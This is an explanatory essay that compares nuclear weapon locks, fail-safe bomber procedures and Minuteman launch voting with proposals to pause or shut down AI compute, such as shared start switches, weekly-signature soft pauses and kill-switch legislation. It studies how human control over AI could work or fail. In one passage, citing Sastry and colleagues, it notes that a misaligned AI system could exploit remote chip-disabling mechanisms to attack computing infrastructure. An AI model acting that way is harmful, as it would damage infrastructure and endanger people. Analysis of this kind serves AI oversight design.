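# Permission to start and permission to continue: nuclear weapon locks and AI compute pauses compared

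## Two kinds of shared authority

When authority over a machine is shared, the people who run it need someone else's agreement for it to work. The United States has kept nuclear weapons under such arrangements for decades. Researchers now propose something similar for large AI data centres, where thousands of specialised chips supply the computing power ("compute") that companies use to train AI systems and run them for customers.

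A warhead sits idle until it receives a code, so withholding the code leaves it as it was. A data centre runs around the clock, and under some of the proposals a missing signature would shut down a working business.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) sketch a shared "start switch" for AI chips, which would begin a job only once every party had signed it. They cite as precedent the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. They call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it. How far the precedent applies depends on what kind of authority the key-holders have, so we first need to define some terms.

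### Three forms of authority

A *holder* is a person, state or body whose consent is needed to change what a system does, or whose order is enough to change it. An executive who has to countersign the company's cheques is a holder. The *operator* is whoever runs the system, such as the driver of a bus. The *default* is what the system does if no holder acts. A door on a spring shuts by default, while a door without one stays where the last person left it.

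*Permission to start* is the consent an idle system needs to start, but not to keep running. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) explains how a group can share a key using the example of a company whose cheques need three executives' signatures. Each executive carries a magnetic card, and the company's signing device accepts any three cards, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a cheque. Once the bank has paid the cheque, the executives who approved it have no further say.

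*Permission to continue* is consent that holders must renew to keep a system running. People give it when they push a modern lawn mower. *Power Lawn Mowers*, from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), describes a federal standard, in force since June 1982, under which the blade turns only while the user grips a bar on the handle and stops within three seconds of release. The standard also requires a secondary control that the user must activate before the mower will work, so one machine can require both permission to start and permission to continue.

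The nearest equivalent in AI hardware is the offline licence, a permit that a chip can check without a constant connection to the issuer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key. These proposals differ in purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests regular signatures mainly so that stolen or smuggled chips stop being useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes offline licences as one part of a "Compute Pause Button" against dangerous training runs, alongside caps on computation, a chip registry and export controls.

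A *stop order* is an instruction to halt a system that would otherwise keep running. An escalator, for example, keeps moving unless someone presses the red button at its foot. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would create a stop order for AI. According to *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026), the bill would require developers to build in a means of shutdown and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order that models threatening catastrophic harm be slowed down or terminated.

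An order to stop an AI system works only if someone can carry it out. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined the crudest method, cutting the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it swiftly within the law. Backup generators and batteries are a further obstacle, since on-site power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

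### Holders of a pause also have to act

Nuclear holders act to start something, while the holders in one of the best-known designs for an AI pause act to keep chips running rather than to stop them. Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) proposes a "soft pause" in which industrial AI chips would continue to run only if three international bodies all signed once a week. Any one of the three could bring about a pause by not signing.

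Both locks stop a machine from operating without valid consent. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter on weapon safety and control, a modern American warhead will not work until a person enters a special signal, which designers may not store inside the weapon. This description also fits Buterin's chip fairly well, except that the chip requires a signature instead of a signal.

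Refusing permission has different effects because nuclear weapons normally stay locked, while AI chips normally run. Withholding a weapon code on an ordinary day has no noticeable effect, but a holder who withholds the weekly signature stops every chip under the scheme, because Buterin designed the signatures so that nobody could authorise one device without authorising all the others. He argues that having the capability to pause would do developers little harm until a critical moment came. That is plausible as long as the signatures arrive on time and no holder uses the deadline to bargain.

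The two permissions are less distinct than their definitions suggest. The start switch in Sastry and colleagues' paper applies to a single training run that has not begun, so a refusal keeps that run from starting, though the chips may be busy with other work. The same paper also describes a chip licence that a regulator renews periodically, and an expired licence would stop or slow a chip already in use. A permission to continue is in effect a series of permissions to start, each short enough that the next falls due while the machine is running. Shortening the interval lets holders react sooner but creates more occasions for something to go wrong.

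Some pause designs need no recurring consent. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause of perhaps ten years. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher in the group, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers would stop making chips suited to training new models and instead make chips that are practical only for running existing ones. Because this limit depends on which chips are made, it would hold without weekly signatures and could not be lifted quickly by signing.

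### The counting rule

When several holders share a permission, the number who must consent also determines how many refusals are enough to stop the system. If there are *n* holders and the system runs only when at least *k* of them consent, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop it.

The proof is by subtraction. If *m* holders refuse, *n* − *m* remain. The system still runs if at least *k* remain, which means *m* is at most *n* − *k*. It therefore stops when *n* − *k* + 1 holders refuse.

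If all three holders must sign (3 of 3), the rule gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so any one of them can stop the system. If only two must sign (2 of 3), it gives 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so stopping the system takes two holders.

Shamir showed how to build such a rule into a key. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *k* points determine a curve of degree *k* − 1. He hides the key as the curve's height at zero and gives each holder one other point on the curve. Any *k* holders can reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but *k* − 1 holders learn nothing about it, because a curve through their points exists for every possible key. If the group can act only by mutual consent, he wrote, each member's veto can paralyse it, and the choice of *k* and *n* determines how large a minority can block.

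The number of holders needed to run the system and the number needed to stop it always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of holders. Requiring more signatures therefore makes it harder to run the system wrongly but easier to stop it wrongly, unless designers also add holders. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three people to run the system and three to stop it. With only three holders, no rule can require three people for both.

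In the mathematics of voting, this symmetry is called duality. In a *simple game*, every group of players either can carry a decision (a winning coalition) or cannot. *The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) gives the standard definition of a *dual* game, in which a group wins exactly when the remaining players together would lose the original game. The dual of a *k* of *n* rule is an *n* − *k* + 1 of *n* rule, and taking the dual twice returns the original. For a stop order, *k* is the number who must agree to halt the machine, and *n* − *k* + 1 is the number who can keep it going by withholding agreement.

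The holders are often not interchangeable, although everything above assumes they are. Valentiner and Volić define a *vetoer* as a player without whom no coalition can win, and give the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example. A vetoer can block a decision alone, however many others support it.

### What silence means

A holder can refuse, or can fail to answer because of illness, a cyberattack or a broken line. The lock works the same way in both cases, and if no answer arrives, the default outcome takes effect.

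A permission to continue differs from a stop order in what happens when a holder falls silent. With three holders, a 3 of 3 permission to continue requires approval from all of them, while any one of them may give a stop order. If all three answer every time, the results are identical, since one objection halts the machine under either arrangement. But if one holder falls silent while the other two are content, the machine stops under the permission to continue and keeps running under the stop order.

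The same choice exists for systems that normally do nothing. In the table, "stop" includes staying idle and "go" includes starting up.

| | Silence means stop | Silence means go |
|---|---|---|
| **Normally idle** | An American warhead with a coded lock: no code, no arming | Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand": can send launch orders after a nuclear strike has destroyed the commanders |
| **Normally running** | AI chips under the soft pause: no weekly signatures, no computing | An AI model in ordinary service: carries on unless someone gives and enforces a stop order |

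Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, fits its cell with one qualification. The system relies on sensors that detect signs of a nuclear attack, such as light, radioactivity and shock waves, as well as on silence from the commanders. But its purpose is to allow a launch even when no commanders are alive, which is the opposite of a coded lock's purpose.

If silence means stop, there will be *unwanted stops*, halts that the holders did not intend or that the danger did not justify. If silence means go, there will be *missed stops*, failures to halt when halting was warranted. The counting rule strongly affects how often unwanted stops occur. Suppose three holders must renew a permission every week, and each independently fails to renew one week in a hundred. Under 3 of 3, the chance of a halt in a given week is about 3 percent, and the chance of at least one halt in a year is about 79 percent.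 Under 2 of 3, a halt requires two holders to fail in the same week, and the yearly chance falls to about 1.5 percent. The failure rate here is only illustrative, and real failures may affect several holders at once.

A 2 of 3 rule is worse than a 3 of 3 rule when only one holder has seen a real danger. That holder can halt the machine alone under 3 of 3, but under 2 of 3 the machine keeps running until a second holder agrees to halt it.

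### Three questions

Arrangements with the same lock can work very differently in practice, depending on what conduct the holders are rewarded for, what a holder can gain by withholding agreement, and what happens when a holder doesn't respond.

A lawn mower's user has simple incentives, being both the operator and the holder of authority, as well as the person the blade could injure. Shared authority splits the roles of operator and holder. For AI training runs, Sastry and colleagues name government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible holders, and add that such holders should have incentives to judge the risk accurately. This condition is hard to meet, because a holder who halts a running system faces immediate costs and may never be able to prove that the danger was real, while a holder who leaves a weapon locked in peacetime doesn't have to justify the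 decision. Over time, holders who must decide whether a system keeps running may start to give approval without checking the risk.

A *holdout* is a holder who refuses consent, whether from real objection or to extract something in return. How much a holdout can demand depends on the counting rule and the cost of a halt. If a week's halt costs an operator 100 million dollars, any single holder under a 3-of-3 rule could ask for a concession worth nearly that much, and the operator might still do better to pay. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a lone holdout can demand nothing because the other two signatures suffice, so two holders would have to refuse together. Sastry and colleagues note that multiparty control spreads power, since nobody can go ahead alone, but may also concentrate enormous power in each party that has a veto.

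A signature can be missing because of an attack as well as an official's forgetfulness. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious actors, or even a misaligned AI system, could use a remote mechanism for disabling chips to attack computing infrastructure, causing heavy financial losses and, in some circumstances, endangering people. With a 3 of 3 weekly signature, an attacker could force a halt without forging anything, by keeping one signature from being published before the deadline, whereas arming a locked warhead would require the code.

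## Coded locks on American nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, and allied crews operated many of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. The Atomic Energy Act required the United States to keep possession of the weapons. American custodians therefore controlled the permission to start, but on some bases they had little besides a rifle to enforce it.

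### From an inspection to a presidential order

In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, inspected more than fifteen weapon installations in eight countries. The following February, the committee wrote to President Kennedy, calling the custody system "fictional" and warning of unauthorised use (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). By one account, the inspectors asked a lone American sentry at a German airfield how he would stop a pilot from taking off with a bomb. When the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist travelling with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

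Agnew also proposed an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. At a closed session recorded by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that the group had wanted protection against a seizure of the weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an allied country. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* mentions evidence that Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation thought of such a lock before Agnew, in 1957 or 1958, but did not pursue the idea.

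Three weapons laboratories worked on the locks. Los Alamos outlined a prototype in January 1961. Sandia developed a simple combination lock for the Jupiter missiles in Europe. It would add a delay of two to four hours for an intruder who could take the warhead apart. Livermore's more elaborate lock would also resist tampering, but the laboratory needed several more years to develop it and could not fit it to existing weapons.

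In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to putting locks on every nuclear weapon assigned or due to be assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The narrowest covered Jupiter missiles and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and Wiesner expected it to take until June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which included American carrier aircraft in European waters and had an estimated completion date of August 1964. He also ordered urgent research on better locks.

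Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock, in order of technical difficulty:

1. to stop a deranged individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat;
4. to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought the available hardware would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from unauthorised use. Protecting against seizure would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had built one yet.

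Historians and engineers still disagree about what the locks were meant to guard against. Stein and Feaver (1987), in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a short history of PALs, name accidents, terrorists, allies and battlefield commanders acting on their own. In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) argued more narrowly that the locks addressed physical capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. The congressional inspection supports him on the main motive, since the committee was alarmed by allied custody. But Wiesner's list includes American forces, so they were at least a secondary concern.

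Installation took much longer than Wiesner estimated. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority, and by July 1964 the Department of Defense (1964) had a schedule of requirements running to 1966. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the Secretary of Defense learned that many short-range weapons still had no PAL. The services needed about two more years to finish installing them, and in 1981 roughly half of the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

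### How the lock works

The detonators in a nuclear weapon need a burst of high-voltage electricity, which the weapon builds up while it is arming. A PAL interrupts the arming circuits so that the voltage cannot build up. In the Los Alamos prototype, a small coded receiver sat deep inside the weapon, and a cable ran from it to a connector that the crew could reach. The receiver closed a switch and completed the circuits only if the crew sent the right code through the connector.

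After entering the right code, the crew still has to arm the weapon. Nuclear Weapon Archive explains that sensors then block detonation until they detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as a period of free fall followed by particular pressures and temperatures. Unlike the PAL, which stops people from using the weapon without authorization, the sensors mainly prevent accidents.

Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code. Keeping it at a distant headquarters gives leaders tight control, but the code then has to reach the weapon in time. If the American officer beside the weapon holds it, there is no delay, but the lock adds little protection beyond that officer's own judgement. Commanders could also give different weapons different codes, which would limit the damage from a leak but make distribution harder.

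The code unlocks the weapon but does not give a crew the right to use it. That right comes from a separate order to fire, which the crew cannot carry out without the code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) sets out a further division for weapons assigned to allied units in NATO. NATO commanders send authority for the mission to the allied unit, American commanders send authority to release the weapon to the American custodians, and the custodians hand it over only after a valid order has come through both channels.

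Many locks also split the code between two people. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, arming the weapon requires two different codes entered at nearly the same time, and custodians usually change the codes on a regular schedule. Because both codes are needed (a 2 of 2 permission), either person can keep the weapon locked.

A short code is safe only if an intruder cannot keep guessing. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so if each guess took, say, ten seconds, someone could try them all in about 28 hours. If the lock stopped accepting codes after, say, five wrong tries, the chance of success would be one in 2,000. Later versions limited the number of tries and used longer codes.

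| Lock | Code | Response to wrong codes | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three to five digits | No automatic limit | Blocks access to a part or socket needed for arming |
| Category A | Four digits | No limit listed | Electromechanical switch inside the weapon |
| Category B | Four digits | Lockout on later versions | Crews can operate it from an aircraft cockpit |
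| Category C | Six digits | Lockout | Longer code |
| Category D | Six digits, several valid codes | Lockout | One transmission can unlock a chosen group of weapons |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Lockout or disablement | Much longer code |

Category D's multiple codes gave commanders finer control by letting them release some weapons and keep others locked. One version accepts any of six unlock codes, which makes a guess six times as likely to succeed as it would be with a single code. Five guesses would still have only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of including a correct code.

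Longer codes do not stop a thief who opens the weapon and works around the lock. Stein and Feaver write that Livermore scientists gave up on building an indestructible lock in 1961 and tried instead to build a weapon that would stop working if tampered with. By 1964 they had shown that this was possible. Some later weapons contain active protection systems, which detect tampering and disable critical parts of the warhead.

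### Disabling a weapon on purpose

Custodians can also disable a weapon themselves. The 1996 Defense Department manual lists this function, *command disablement*, separately from the PAL and active protection. Activating it stops critical components of the warhead from working, by methods that range from non-violent to destroying parts. On some weapons, a special code triggers it.

The need was already apparent in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The Jupiters in Turkey had no PALs yet, and although Americans held the warheads, Turkey controlled the missiles. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without the president's explicit permission. Wiesner's plan from the same year included a milder measure for some bombs and short-range weapons, whose custodians would keep the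 arming plug in a safe that could destroy it.

A PAL protects a weapon as long as nobody supplies the code. It gives less assurance if enemy troops are about to capture the weapon along with people who know the code. In that case, custodians can use command disablement, which stops the warhead from working even for someone who has the code. The weapon may then have to go back to the factory before anyone can use it again, so custodians can't disable a weapon as casually as they can withhold a code. A mistaken or malicious command would disable their own side's weapons.

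### The always/never dilemma

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever it gives a valid order and never to go off otherwise. These goals conflict, because most measures that help with one hurt the other. Feaver (1992), in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, calls this the always/never dilemma. Removing the locks and giving every crew authority to fire would help ensure that the weapons always worked, while storing the warheads in pieces under a distant guard would help prevent anyone from misusing them.

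The effect of a lock on "always" depends on one probability. Suppose a weapon works 95 percent of the time once a crew has everything it needs, and the code reaches a crew that has received a valid order with probability *c*. The weapon then works when ordered with probability 0.95 × *c*. If *c* is 1, the lock costs nothing. If *c* is 0.8, the figure drops to 76 percent, and one valid order in five goes to a weapon that the crew can't unlock. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

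The 1962 argument over PALs was largely about *c*. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war. He feared that American troops would be unable to use their own weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or a link had failed. He also feared that a rushed device could leave the country "disarmed in effect". He accepted that the locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but doubted that weapons wholly in American hands should have them.

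The committee that had first promoted the locks partly agreed with him. Holifield complained that the administration had gone further than the inspectors intended. He thought locks on weapons aboard American ships could cause delay without adding needed protection. The worry about communications also had a practical basis, since his committee had found that one base in Europe depended on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander in Paris.

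Wiesner had already answered that a commander who can send a "go" order can send a combination by the same route, and that without such a route there is no control over the weapons at all. If necessary, leaders could also release the combinations to the custodians in the field and return to the arrangement that existed before the locks.

This reasoning works if the order and the code travel together, because a broken line then stops both, and the lock doesn't block any order that would otherwise have arrived. It fails if a crew may fire without a further order, for example because leaders delegated launch authority in advance. Lemnitzer's example of a destroyed headquarters is strongest in that case. The two men disagreed partly about how reliable a radio link would be, but also about whether a unit that had lost contact should be able to fire.

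The Joint Chiefs also argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. Blair (2014), reviewing a history of nuclear accidents by the journalist Eric Schlosser, concluded that the perceived need for usable weapons had overridden concern for their safety. The Navy's practice also followed the Chiefs' reasoning. Its weapons at sea had no PALs, since submarines are hard to reach by radio and an ally or an invading army is unlikely to seize one. Launching a submarine's missiles instead required several keys and the participation of much of the crew.

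### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, who wrote that review, had been a launch officer for Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. He is also the source of the best-known story about nuclear codes. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had set their unlock code to eight zeros so that the safeguard could not interfere with a wartime launch. He and his colleagues checked that nobody had dialled in any other digit as part of their launch checklist. When Blair told this to Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, McNamara was outraged because he had believed that the missiles had working locks.

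Blair called these locks PALs, which Bellovin considers a mistake. A PAL is inside the warhead, behind its tamper-resistant barrier. The panel with the zeros was in the underground launch centre and belonged to a separate system for controlling the missile. The 1996 Defense Department manual makes the same distinction, listing PALs among the warhead's features and a "Positive Enable System" for intercontinental missiles. The story is therefore about a lock on launching a missile, and doesn't show that anyone left a PAL set to zeros.

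In response to questions from the House Armed Services Committee, the Air Force denied that crews had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, as Nextgov reported in *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force also said that a crew first has to unlock the missile, and two separate launch centres then have to command the launch, using codes that the centres do not store.

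In his reply, Blair (2015) quoted three Air Force documents. In the first, a technical manual from June 1973, the eight code dials are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". Its launch checklist has a crew member turn a switch to unlock the missile, but includes no step for entering a code. In the second, a manual from March 1978, the dials have a different normal setting and the checklist has a new step, "Insert unlock code". Blair describes this as the first mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

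The third document, SAC's official history for 1977, explains the change. SAC wanted to let one member of a two-person crew sleep on duty, which would weaken the rule that two people must always watch each other. To compensate, it removed the "launch enable code" from the launch centres and fitted new panels. From then on a crew could unlock its missiles only with a code sent in the launch order.

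This is strong evidence for the most important part of Blair's claim. Before 1977, everything a crew needed to unlock its missiles was in the launch centre, so nobody outside could prevent a launch by withholding a code. SAC's historians recorded this at the time and had no stake in the later dispute. The Air Force's description of codes kept outside the centres fits only the system after 1977. My main reservation is that Blair selected the passages on which the case relies.

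The evidence for the zeros is a little weaker. The 1973 manual gives zeros as the dial setting for normal conditions, and Blair's testimony and the checklist's lack of a code-entry step indicate that the dials stayed there during a launch. But the manual also refers to a "secure code" that the panel passed on when a crew member turned the switch. The equipment may have stored that code, with zeros as a neutral position on the dials. If so, the Air Force's denial could be literally true even though Blair was right that crews needed no secret from outside.

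The dates are the least certain part of the claim. News reports said the zeros were in use from 1962 to 1977, but Blair served as a launch officer only from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO commands but not missiles in American silos. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials were still postponing a decision on locks for Minuteman in August 1963. The claim is therefore much better supported for the early 1970s than for the preceding decade.

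Even without a secret code, the two-person rule and the launch keys were supposed to prevent a lone officer from launching a missile. According to Blair, however, crew members had long broken the rule by sleeping on duty. A secret code would have mattered most if an entire crew had attempted an unauthorized launch or if attackers had captured a launch centre, the danger he had raised with Congress in the 1970s.

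### Who pays for a refusal

Withholding a weapon code on an ordinary day harms nobody, unlike refusing a company's request to begin an AI training run, so refusal can become a permanent habit. For the same reason, whoever holds the code has little bargaining power in peacetime. An ally whose aircraft carried locked American bombs had given up the power to use them alone, but would feel the loss only in a war.

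In a war, the locks could cause enormous harm, first to the troops with the locked weapons. The armed services therefore judged the locks by how they would perform in the worst case. Personal distrust made matters worse. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals disliked Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he didn't trust them.

These incentives gave SAC a reason to weaken a lock, and the weakness was hard to detect in peacetime. A missile sitting in its silo looks the same whether its code is secret or its crew already has it, so a president could find out which was true only by inspecting the equipment and procedures. In 2004, McNamara still thought that the locks he remembered ordering had worked.

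Once fighting seems close, the possible consequences of withholding the combinations also put pressure on the leader who holds them. Wiesner presented the option of releasing the combinations to the field as reassurance, but a leader who released them would give up the lock's protection when frightened crews and broken communications made unauthorised use more likely. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that, in a limited nuclear war, the flexibility commanders need after a first strike conflicts with the tight control that prevents unauthorised launches.

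The services were more willing to accept locks that had peacetime benefits. In Europe, Bellovin notes, PALs let the Army station nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where Soviet-led forces might overrun them in the first days of a war. At the Minuteman sites, the new panels let SAC run the force with fewer people and allow crew members to sleep. SAC's own history gives crew sleep as the reason for the 1977 change, and Blair's later account traces the change to a wish to save money. Blair had originally linked it to an article he co-wrote that year about terrorist threats, and outside pressure may have helped.

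## Nuclear command when no message arrives

A coded lock leaves a weapon idle if the code never comes. In the late 1950s the US Air Force applied the same rule to bombers already in the air, which would turn back unless a coded order told them to continue. This is the closest precedent in nuclear history for a permission to continue. Governments also built arrangements that allow a launch when no order arrives, so that an enemy couldn't disarm them by killing whoever gives the order.

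### Bombers that turned back

SAC ran the American bomber force as well as the missiles. According to Time's *Fail Safe*, SAC began to cut the time its bombers needed to respond after the Kremlin announced on 26 August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental missile. A faster take-off would save the bombers from a surprise attack, but it left less time to check whether the radar had detected a real attack.

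SAC's answer was a procedure called "fail safe", later known as "positive control". Before take-off, crews learned of a point on their route where they had to turn back if they had not received the "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* set out the steps in April 1958:

1. Radar picks up objects that nobody can identify, and SAC declares an alert.
2. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, or a deputy orders one of scores of prepared war plans, and crews take off from some or all of about 70 bases.
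3. The bombers head for their fail-safe points, which vary with the mission. SAC expects to recognise a false alarm and recall them long before they arrive.
4. A crew that reaches its point without a further order turns round.
5. A crew that does receive an order to go on checks it with base command, runs several cross-checks to rule out a decoy, and needs yet another confirming order before proceeding.

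From September to December 1958, SAC tried a version in which nuclear-armed B-52s stayed in the air around the clock. According to the National Security Archive, the bombers flew from Maine over Canada and Greenland and kept in contact with headquarters through frequent radio messages that needed no reply. They would leave their route for Soviet territory only if they received a "go" code.

The default determined what a bomber would do if a message failed to arrive. The 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (Joint Chiefs of Staff), later published by the State Department, reports that the "go" word reached 95 percent of the aircraft in tests. At that rate, if 100 bombers took off and the president ordered an attack, about five would turn back by mistake. If bombers instead flew on unless recalled, and a recall was as likely to get through, about five of the 100 would continue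 towards their targets after a false alarm.

The same memorandum shows that a dependable check during the flight made the Air Force more willing to relax the check before take-off. Its chief of staff complained that warning was poor, decisions were slow and nobody had the authority to launch the alert force. He told the Joint Chiefs that on 1 March 1958 he had instructed SAC's commander to launch the force automatically in a defence emergency. He wrote that he would not have wanted to do this with missiles, because nobody could turn them back if the alarm proved false.

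He also claimed that launching the bombers in this way carried not "the slightest risk". His tests do not support so strong a claim, because they measured how often the "go" word arrived, not how reliably crews turned back without it. Turning back depended on what crews had learned in their briefing and whether they were willing to follow it.

### The Soviet complaint

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union asked for an urgent meeting of the UN Security Council about American bombers flying towards its borders with nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, made the case in a statement that the United Nations circulated. The Americans said their planes turned back as soon as anyone recognised a false alarm. Gromyko asked what would happen if the generals realised too late that they had mistaken a meteor for a missile. He added that meteors and electronic interference also show up on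 Soviet radar screens, and asked what would follow if the Soviet air force copied the American practice.

The procedure required the bombers to turn back by default, but Gromyko seems to assume in his first question that they would fly on until someone recalled them. Turning back by default protects against a missing message but not a wrong one, so the generals' mistake could still be fatal if it persuaded the president to send the "go" order.

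His point about Soviet radar was harder to answer. American crews knew what to do under the fail-safe rule, but a Soviet officer watching the bombers approach could not know that they would turn round. If both air forces took off on warning, each side could mistake the other's precaution for the start of an attack.

Soviet leaders also worried about the crews. According to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), a classified American study of Soviet media, party leader Nikita Khrushchev warned that a pilot might drop his bombs because of a nervous breakdown or a misunderstood order. Other Soviet statements raised the possibility of "evil intent". The weakness was real, because the procedure relied heavily on the crew.

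The complaint was also propaganda. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service counted 249 Soviet broadcast commentaries on the flights in the two weeks after the protest, compared with 119 in the previous 21 weeks. Soviet listeners heard only 15 of the 249. This suggests Moscow mainly wanted to influence opinion abroad, but it doesn't show whether Gromyko was right about the radar.

The United States denied that the bombers had behaved as he described. Time reported that no SAC plane had ever reached its fail-safe point in a scramble caused by unidentified radar signals. In private, President Eisenhower was distressed that press releases, apparently approved by the Pentagon, had led to the protest, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*. Christian Herter, a senior State Department official, later sent the White House papers showing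 that the fail-safe concept had been public since November 1957.

The Soviet Union withdrew its first draft resolution on 21 April, when it faced defeat by perhaps nine votes to one, according to Time. The United States then proposed an international inspection zone in the Arctic to guard against surprise attack. The record of the UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) shows that ten of the eleven members voted for the American proposal on 2 May and the Soviet Union vetoed it. Only the Soviet Union voted for a second Soviet draft, which called on the United States to stop the flights.

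After the veto, the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, said the complaint looked like an attempt to keep American bombers on the ground, "where they would be sitting ducks for a surprise attack". A bomber that stays on its runway until the president decides can't attack by mistake, but an enemy may destroy it there, which is why SAC wanted a default that applied in the air.

### Where the likeness to AI ends

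Like AI chips under a permission to continue, the bombers needed consent to go on with something they had already begun. But a crew needed that consent only once, whereas chips under a pause scheme with weekly signatures would need it every week for as long as the scheme lasted. After an authentic "go" order, a bomber would continue past the fail-safe point to its target, even if the crew heard nothing more, unless a stop order reached them. Time said the order could be reversed right up to the moment of bombing.

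In normal circumstances, only the president could give the bombers their final order, which passed through General Power to the crews. Nobody else had to countersign it, so no second approver could delay the mission or demand something in return for approval. The matter was over within hours, so no president had to keep refusing for weeks while other people suffered the consequences.

After a false alarm, turning back used little more than fuel and the crew's time, and it returned the aircraft to where it would normally have been, so it was easy to practise. *Time* wrote that SAC constantly scrambled its crews on real and test alerts without telling them which was which. Unplanned false alarms could also end with little lost. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) describes signals in late 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, that suggested an attack on the United States. Bombers loaded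 with hydrogen bombs rushed to their runways before SAC learned that the signals were false.

Even a drill that paused a data centre would interrupt its customers' work. The people who decide whether to give permission to continue would therefore get much less practice at refusing it than SAC's bomber crews had at turning round and flying home.

### Two votes for a Minuteman

Nobody can recall a missile, so its safeguards have to work before launch. The Minuteman force, for example, divides permission to start among several crews. A squadron has five underground launch control centres, each responsible for ten missiles, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*. Two officers staff each centre.

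An officer quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* compares unlocking the missiles with cocking a pistol. To fire them, the crew's two officers turn their keys together, which sends a "launch vote" from their centre. At Delta One, a Cold War control centre, the launch switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*.

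Delta One's missiles also needed a second vote, from another control centre or an airborne command post. The same principle applied decades later. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in its squadron, and two different votes enable a launch.

Leaving the aircraft aside, this is a 2 of 5 permission to start. By the counting rule, four of the five centres would have to stay silent to prevent a launch (5 − 2 + 1 = 4), and even then the remaining centre could combine its vote with one from the air. A single rogue crew cannot launch the missiles alone, but two crews could still launch them if an enemy killed the other three.

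The missiles also have a procedure for when their crews stop responding. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* describes a prompt that the officers must answer every six hours with what amounts to a stand-down order. If they don't answer within ten minutes, the missiles start checking for a launch command from an aircraft.

The missiles do not fire unless they receive a valid command, which someone has to give. A crew's silence changes where the missiles will accept that command from. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian quoted by The War Zone, added that any other control centre can respond in place of the silent one.

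### Passing authority on

Nuclear states have often prepared for losing contact with their commanders by arranging for someone else to take over. The US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a general in the air in a converted tanker packed with radio equipment. According to Time's *SAC'S Deadly Daily Dozen*, this was to keep control of the bombers if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground.

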